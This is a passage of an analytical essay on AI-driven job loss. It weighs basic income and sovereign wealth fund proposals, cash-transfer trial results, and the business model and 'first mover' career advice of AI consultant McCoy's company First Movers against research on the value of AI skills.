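The idea had gained supporters, however. The Fulcrum's *Sovereign wealth fund* names Trump, Vice President J.D. Vance, Senator Bernie Sanders and California Governor Gavin Newsom as backers of different versions. In June 2026 Sanders proposed that AI companies hand over shares worth 50% of their value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving a national fund 5% of the company and wants its competitors to do the same.

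### What a fund could pay

McCoy put Norway's fund at $1.7 trillion, and it has since grown to well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen. If Norway paid out 3% a year, roughly what its budget rule allows the government to spend, each citizen would get nearly $12,000, similar to a basic income. But Norway has fewer than six million people, and the United States would need a much larger fund to pay that much to each of its roughly 270 million adults.

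| Fund | Value | Yearly payout at 3% | Per US adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of an AI company worth $1 trillion | $50 billion | $1.5 billion | $6 |
| Half of two such companies | $1 trillion | $30 billion | $110 |
| Norway's fund, at McCoy's figure | $1.7 trillion | $51 billion | $190 |
| Fund needed to pay $10,000 each | $90 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $10,000 |

The first two rows show the scale of Altman's and Sanders's proposals, since OpenAI and Anthropic could each be worth $1 trillion or more once they go public, according to Prospect. Even $10,000 a year would not replace most people's pay. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, and replacing all of it would take a fund of about $400 trillion.

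A $1.7 trillion fund growing by 5% a year after payouts would take about 80 years to reach $90 trillion, but at 20% it would take only 22. Higher returns would also let the fund pay out a larger share. If it paid out 10% a year, $27 trillion would be enough.

Cheaper goods would reduce the amount people need. Suppose someone spends $4,000 of the $10,000 on housing, and the price of everything else falls by 80%. The same purchases would then cost $5,200, and the fund could be about half the size. Housing prices would probably fall more slowly. Shapiro estimates that labor accounts for 30–50% of the cost of building a house, and robots cannot make more land where people want to live.

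A government could also tax the owners of the machines without saving up a fund first. A $10,000 UBI would cost $2.7 trillion a year, about 9% of America's roughly $30 trillion economy. That would be an enormous new tax today, but if output tripled, the same UBI would take only 3% of it. The UBI is therefore affordable in the kind of boom that McCoy expects, but very hard to pay for if AI destroys jobs without much growth.

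Taxing only the profits from robots, as her 2024 proposal implies, would be less reliable. If robot makers compete hard, much of the gain will go to customers through lower prices, leaving less profit to tax. The government would also be losing revenue from individual income and payroll taxes, which Shapiro says supply at least four-fifths of federal revenue. Taxes on capital would have to make up that loss as well as pay for the UBI.

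### What the cash trials found

In the largest recent American trial, the nonprofit OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group of 2,000 others $50 a month. The first results, published in 2024, showed that those who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less a week than the comparison group and were two percentage points less likely to be in the labor force. Their incomes, not counting the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower. They had less stress and more reliable access to food in the first year, but these benefits faded.

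The charity GiveDirectly has given cash to more than 20,000 people in rural Kenya, some of whom will receive monthly payments for 12 years. Early results showed no fall in total work, though people moved from wage labor into their own businesses. A little money buys much more there, and many recipients had lacked the capital to start a business.

In *Understanding Post-Labor Economics in Six Easy Steps*, Shapiro cites more encouraging American pilots. In Stockton, California, 125 people received $500 a month, and more of them moved into full-time work. Cook County, Illinois, paid the same amount to 3,250 families, who reported less stress. He calls the evidence for basic income "unambiguous" and includes higher employment among its benefits, but the OpenResearch trial, which paid much more and had more participants than Stockton's, found lower employment.

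A small fall in work matters today because people's work produces most of what a UBI would buy. It would hardly matter if machines produced those things instead, so the most common objection to UBI, that people would work less, loses much of its force in the future McCoy describes.

Basic income trials cannot show how people would fare in a post-labor economy. Participants can still look for a job, and they know the payments will end. The money also comes from outside their community, whereas a national UBI would have to tax the same economy it supports. Landlords could raise rents knowing that every tenant had received the money. A trial of a few years also cannot show whether voters would keep supporting people who may never work again.

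### Standing without a job

Even a generous UBI might not replace the respect that people get from work. McCoy acknowledges this problem, which she calls a "purpose crisis", and hopes that community volunteering will give people a new identity. Shapiro points to Charles Darwin and Socrates as members of a leisure class who used their free time well. But Darwin already had wealth and social rank, which a laid-off call center worker receiving a monthly payment would lack.

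Retirement is a better example, because retired people live without wages and mostly keep their neighbors' respect. Nobody expects them to work. Some of the shame of unemployment comes from being out of work while others have jobs, and that shame should fade if most people stop working. The years before then could be much harder, because some people would still be building careers while others lived on the payment. Many jobs also bring little respect, and people who leave them might mainly miss the company and routine.

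### The fear of dependence

By February 2026 McCoy had turned against the kind of UBI she expected. She told Povolni the country would probably get "some form of UBI", but that it would arrive through digital ID and total surveillance, and she doubted people would own anything. This was part of the change she described when she said she was no longer an "AGI utopian". She ties this fear to claims of a planned pandemic and a plot to depopulate the earth, for which there is no evidence.

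She was worried about surveillance before this interview. In March 2025 her podcast discussed a prediction by Oracle's Larry Ellison that constant monitoring would keep citizens on their best behavior. The same episode warned that "the same elites" might control blockchain systems, though an episode four days earlier had recommended paying the UBI through a blockchain.

The worry is reasonable even without a conspiracy. A government that pays everyone has to make sure that nobody collects twice, so it must be able to identify people. Identifying them need not reveal what they buy, and governments already do it to pay pensions. The danger would be greater if officials could track spending or attach conditions to the money, because someone with no wage would have to accept those terms. McCoy's blockchain might add to the problem, since a public record of payments could expose recipients unless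 the system hid their identities.

Shapiro worries that the government can "turn the tap off". In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) answer this kind of worry by noting that almost every developed country already supports large groups whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. This is good evidence that such support can last, though it comes from societies where most voters expect to grow old and governments depend on workers for taxes. A government that got its revenue from a few owners of machines would have less reason to listen to everyone else.

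Those owners could also fight the taxes. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI and a guest on *Leaders of AI*, expects them to have so much power to resist that a UBI would be a bare subsistence payment to keep people quiet. glia.ca's *Universal Basic Income is an opportunity for the end of Oligarchic Inequity* (2025) quotes the passage in which he says this.

Trammell and Ho rank the alternatives by how much control each gives citizens. With a UBI, people can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund also gives the state a shareholder's vote, and a claim on dividends even if the company moves abroad. Giving people their own shares removes the state as intermediary. For the most control, they imagine giving citizens switches that could shut down some of the machines, as a substitute for going on strike.

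Under public ownership, a government that depends on AI dividends may hesitate to regulate AI companies. Prospect suspects this is why Altman is willing to give up 5% of his company. Norway still issues licenses for new oil and gas projects in the Arctic.

Legal protection can also be incomplete. Alaska's constitution protects the money in its fund but not the dividend, which the legislature sets each year. ImpactAlpha's *Joseph Blasi* values the fund at $85 billion, or about $115,000 per resident, yet the dividend was $1,702 in 2024 and Prospect now puts it at around $1,000. Privately owned shares would be safer from a yearly budget vote, but they too depend on the state respecting property rights. People who want such guarantees would do better to demand them while governments still need their taxes and employers still need their work.

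## The advice to become a first mover

McCoy advises her viewers to adopt AI before most other people do. They can do this on their own, whereas a basic income or a national fund would depend on politicians. She also sells training and consulting to help them adopt it.

### Sarah, Michael and the list of tasks

McCoy told Povolni's listeners to start by writing down what they do each day and what they love doing, then to pick out the tasks they dislike or that take too much time. For each of those tasks, she said, they should ask, "how can I take myself out without losing?" She thinks most people forget the last two words, plug in poor AI, and lose clients because their work gets worse.

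Automating tasks well takes practical skills, such as training a chatbot to write in a particular style or connecting several agents into a workflow. McCoy admits that the specialists she has hired know more about some of this than she does. She also tells people to put emotional intelligence ahead of IQ, because she expects machines to take over the intellectual side of work. Her examples are connecting with colleagues, running a team and managing a project. Advice on her podcast, *AI, AGI & The Future of Work*, in March 2025 also included having several sources of income. By 2026 she was also telling people to get their finances "as high as you can right now" and then, she hoped, get out if AI ever became self-aware.

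An episode from February 2025 contrasts two characters, Sarah and Michael, who face the same changes. Sarah (not the Sarah who lives on a basic income in 2030) fears AI and clings to the past while her skills go out of date. Michael is curious about AI, uses it to extend his creativity and thrives. The moral is that adaptability matters more than technical skill. The sales page of First Movers includes a similar account from a business owner, who reports keeping an employee who was learning AI and dismissing one who "wasn't embracing" it.

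The story overstates how much attitude matters. Employers have cut back on hiring young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, though people in their early twenties are unlikely to be the most afraid of new software. It also matters who benefits from the time saved. A business owner who automates half the day's tasks can take on more clients or go home early, but an employee who does the same may get extra work for the same pay, or show the employer that the job takes only half the hours. The advice therefore suits the entrepreneurs and agency owners who buy McCoy's courses better than the administrators whose jobs she expects to disappear.

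### The MOVERS method

McCoy, in *the M.O.V.E.R.S. mentality*, a newsletter from 2025, describes six steps that her consultants take with a business:

1. Measure readiness: they find out how well the team understands AI, with blunt questions such as whether everyone uses the same ChatGPT account.
2. Opportunity discovery: they look for the places where AI would help most.
3. Value prioritization: they estimate the return on each opportunity.
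4. Essential wins: they choose easy projects that should show results within 30 days.
5. Roadmap KPIs (key performance indicators): they send a detailed plan and ask whether the client wants coaching or a finished system.
6. Stakeholder forecast: they project revenue and efficiency gains, which helps to persuade whoever has to approve the spending.

Most of this advice is ordinary good practice for a company buying software. It is also part of a sales process, in which the free 90-minute call leads to services that start at $10,000.

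McCoy warned in the newsletter that "by this time next year" the gap between companies that master AI and those that don't would be "nearly impossible to close". She sent it before her training program opened in May 2025, so that year had ended by May 2026. In mid-2026, however, First Movers still told visitors to its home page that the window to move first was open. If the gap had become impossible to close, more than nine in ten businesses would be unable to catch up, going by the McKinsey figure McCoy cites, and consulting would be of little use to them.

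Her own company's experience supports waiting a little. She told Povolni that First Movers took 16 months to get its AI installations right and that its current systems are much more advanced than the early ones. A business that acted on her warning in 2025 hired a firm that was still learning. McCoy is more patient on her YouTube channel, where she deliberately never reports on a new tool first because she prefers to see what is left "when the dust settles".

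### What First Movers earns

McCoy gave Povolni these monthly figures in February 2026:

| Source | Amount per month | Actual or target |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertising | $9,000–15,000 | Actual |
| Sponsorship | $30,000–40,000 | Actual |
| AI Labs memberships | About $100,000 | Actual |
| Consulting and installations | $300,000–500,000 | Target |

The three actual amounts add up to about $140,000–155,000. McCoy said the company was about halfway to its goal of $500,000 a month, which would leave roughly $100,000 for consulting. The home page later gave a total of $200,000. These are her own revenue figures, before staff pay and other costs.

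AI Labs is McCoy's online school. In *massive R&D AI Labs update*, she offered it to the first 50 members for $150 a month and to later members for $297, and valued the contents at $15,000 a month. By mid-2026 it cost $250 a month and had more than 500 members. She had mentioned 400 students to Povolni, and 400 people paying $250 would bring in exactly the $100,000 she reported. The sales page promises that 98% of students see results "in as little as 7 Days" but doesn't define a result. In a testimonial, one member reports 368 subscribers to a new channel and seven AI bots, but no income.

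Advertising is the smallest of these sources, so the channel is worth more to McCoy for the customers it brings than for its ad revenue. She therefore has a financial reason to stress the danger. In McCoy's *AI workflow tutorial*, another newsletter, "Don't get left behind" comes just after a link for booking a call. The incentive doesn't make her forecast false, but it gives readers a reason to be especially wary of her deadlines, because people who think they have ten years don't need to join this month. McCoy told Povolni that adoption would probably be a struggle for decades, while her sales page warns that the window to become a leader "is closing much faster than you think".

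### What AI skills are worth

The best evidence for her advice comes from a hiring experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026). The researchers showed 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in Britain and the United States, pairs of invented résumés for office assistant, graphic designer and software engineer jobs, and asked which candidate they would interview. Because the researchers assigned AI skills to the résumés at random, the results don't simply reflect ambitious people being more likely to learn AI.

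Listing AI skills raised a candidate's chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. It also partly or fully offset the disadvantage of being about 60 instead of about 32, or of having less education. Graphic designers gained least, since recruiters for those jobs were more skeptical of AI. Recruiters who rarely used AI also gave the skills much less weight. The recruiters' choices were hypothetical, but the result suggests that Michael would get more interviews than Sarah.

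In the experiment, a certificate from LinkedIn, a university or a technology company usually added little to a candidate's own claim to have the skill. An exception was office assistants without higher education, whose chance of an interview rose by up to 25 percentage points if they had AI skills backed by a university certificate. First Movers also advertises certifications, but a small company's certificate would probably help a candidate less than a university's.

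Pay is also higher in jobs that ask for AI skills. Stephany and colleagues cite earlier research that found a premium of about 20% in job advertisements, and *AI reshapes global labour market into two distinct paths, rewarding human skills* (2026), by the consultancy PwC, puts it at 62%. PwC also found that jobs requiring specific AI skills were growing by 69%, compared with 9% for all jobs. But employers that want AI skills may pay more for other reasons, and the people they hire may have other advantages, so taking a course may not raise a worker's pay by either amount.

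McCoy's advice about emotional intelligence also has some support. PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) finds that the jobs most exposed to AI are adding tasks that rely on empathy, judgment and creativity 2.5 times as fast as the least exposed. In the United States, some of the most exposed entry-level jobs now demand skills once expected of senior staff, such as leadership and mentoring. Postings for these jobs grew by 35% between 2019 and 2025, while postings for the rest fell by 10%. This may be a problem for beginners, because people usually learn to lead a team by working in one.

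Learning AI also pays better in some occupations than in others. PwC uses Autor and Thompson's distinction between technology that takes over the easy part of a job and technology that takes over the hard part. It estimates that AI is raising the expertise required in 22% of advertised jobs and lowering it in 52%. Since 2021, advertised salaries have grown by 37% in the first group and 26% in the second, which includes software developers and medical secretaries. In the second group, AI helps existing workers do the job, but it also helps newcomers do it.

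*How not to lose your job to AI*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives advice much like McCoy's. Its main practical tip is to learn to use AI to solve real problems, which it says most people can probably do in their current job.

### Moving into a growing job

A worker whose occupation is shrinking needs more than skill with AI. Ramírez and colleagues found that employers' demand for AI fluency has grown 11-fold since 2022, and demand for adaptability fivefold, so McCoy's choice of skills is sound. The 11-fold growth is less dramatic than it sounds, though, because so few employers asked for AI fluency before ChatGPT.

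Only one in seven of the workers who may have to change occupations has a direct path to a growing one. Almost half face what McKinsey calls an "unpaved" path, which can involve a large skills gap, lower pay or a new credential. About 85% of growing jobs require a credential or certification, and many of these jobs are in healthcare and construction. Learning to build a writing bot may make an office clerk better at clerical work, but the clerk would still need a license to work as a nurse.

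These figures come from a model of which moves are feasible, and they don't measure how many people succeed after retraining. The record of call center workers is closer to a real test, and few of them moved on to better-paid fields. Most of those workers probably had no special training, so a good course might improve their chances, but Michael's easy success would still be unusual.

### How long a head start lasts

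An early adopter earns the most before its competitors start using AI. Suppose an agency charges $500 for an article that costs $400 to produce, and AI cuts the cost to $50. The agency now makes $450 an article instead of $100. Once competitors have the same tool, they can undercut the agency. If the price falls to $90, the agency makes $40 an article, less than it did before AI.

McCoy saw this happen at Content at Scale, the AI writing company she worked for, once cheap chatbots could do the same job. Her first agency fared better. In 2014 it let customers order writing through an online shop. Many competitors copied the idea, yet the agency kept growing and she was able to sell it. Customers and a reputation are harder to copy than a tool. The audience she built for her clone is a similar asset, though she nearly lost it by moving before viewers were ready.

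PwC's company data show large gaps in productivity growth, but not whether early adopters stay ahead. Productivity at the companies most exposed to AI has grown by 34% since 2018, and by 163% at the top fifth of them. Exposure measures how much of a company's work AI could affect, not how early the company adopted it. The comparison also starts four years before ChatGPT, so some of the leaders were probably already pulling ahead before its release. PwC attributes the biggest gains to companies redesigning how they operate. If that is right, the lead could last for some time, because competitors can buy the same software quickly but may need years to reorganize.

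Not everyone can have a head start. In the hiring experiment, recruiters had to choose one of two candidates, so anything that improved one candidate's odds lowered the other's. If both had listed the same AI skills, neither would have gained an edge. Some of the benefit can be shared, since workers who get more done may all earn more if there is enough demand for what they make. But McCoy promises people a place ahead of others, and that advantage disappears as more people take her advice.

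Her advice also conflicts with her forecast of superintelligence by 2027. An AI that capable could choose its own tools and write its own instructions, so there would be little need for people trained to do this. Skill at chaining several models together was valuable when she joined Content at Scale in 2023, but by 2026 she was telling Povolni that Claude could outwrite any human with one prompt and one trained project. If her forecast comes true quickly, such skills will soon lose their value, and if it comes true slowly, there is less reason to hurry to learn them.

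Adaptability should last longer than any particular skill, which favors Michael's approach. But it helps only while there is still paid work to adapt to. Emotional intelligence may not protect workers permanently either, since Shapiro expects machines to surpass people in empathy too.

### One clone and five producers

First Movers itself shows how AI can replace a person and create jobs at the same time. The clone took over McCoy's work on camera, yet her video team grew from one person to five. Its Filipino producers feed each script to the clone, correct its pronunciation of words with two pronunciations, add effects, and create footage of McCoy in studios she has never visited. The company now makes 15 to 30 videos a week. Each video takes less of McCoy's time, so she can publish far more, and every one still needs some human work.

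This growth fits a wider pattern, since PwC found that headcount grew by 52% at the companies most exposed to AI and by 36% at the least exposed. But First Movers needs far fewer people than McCoy's old business did. According to her sales page, a team of seven brings in at least a million dollars a year, which took about 100 people at her writing agency. The two companies sell different things, so AI doesn't explain the whole difference. Still, the four new video jobs are far fewer than the writing jobs that a company like hers no longer needs.

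### Earning while it lasts

McCoy's best reply to these objections is that the advantage doesn't have to last. If it is brief, people should earn as much as they can while they have it, because their savings will outlast it. This fits her forecast well. If wages fall and machine owners prosper, someone who has already invested high pay will be better off than someone who waited.

Few employees could save enough in a few years to live on the returns. Someone who earned an extra $20,000 a year for three years and invested all of it at 5% above inflation would have about $63,000. That would yield roughly $3,150 a year, which is a useful cushion, but an income of $40,000 would take $800,000. A successful business owner might save that much in the same period. For employees, the price of training matters too. AI Labs costs $3,000 a year, and someone who learned the same skills at work with a $20-a-month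 chatbot could save most of that.
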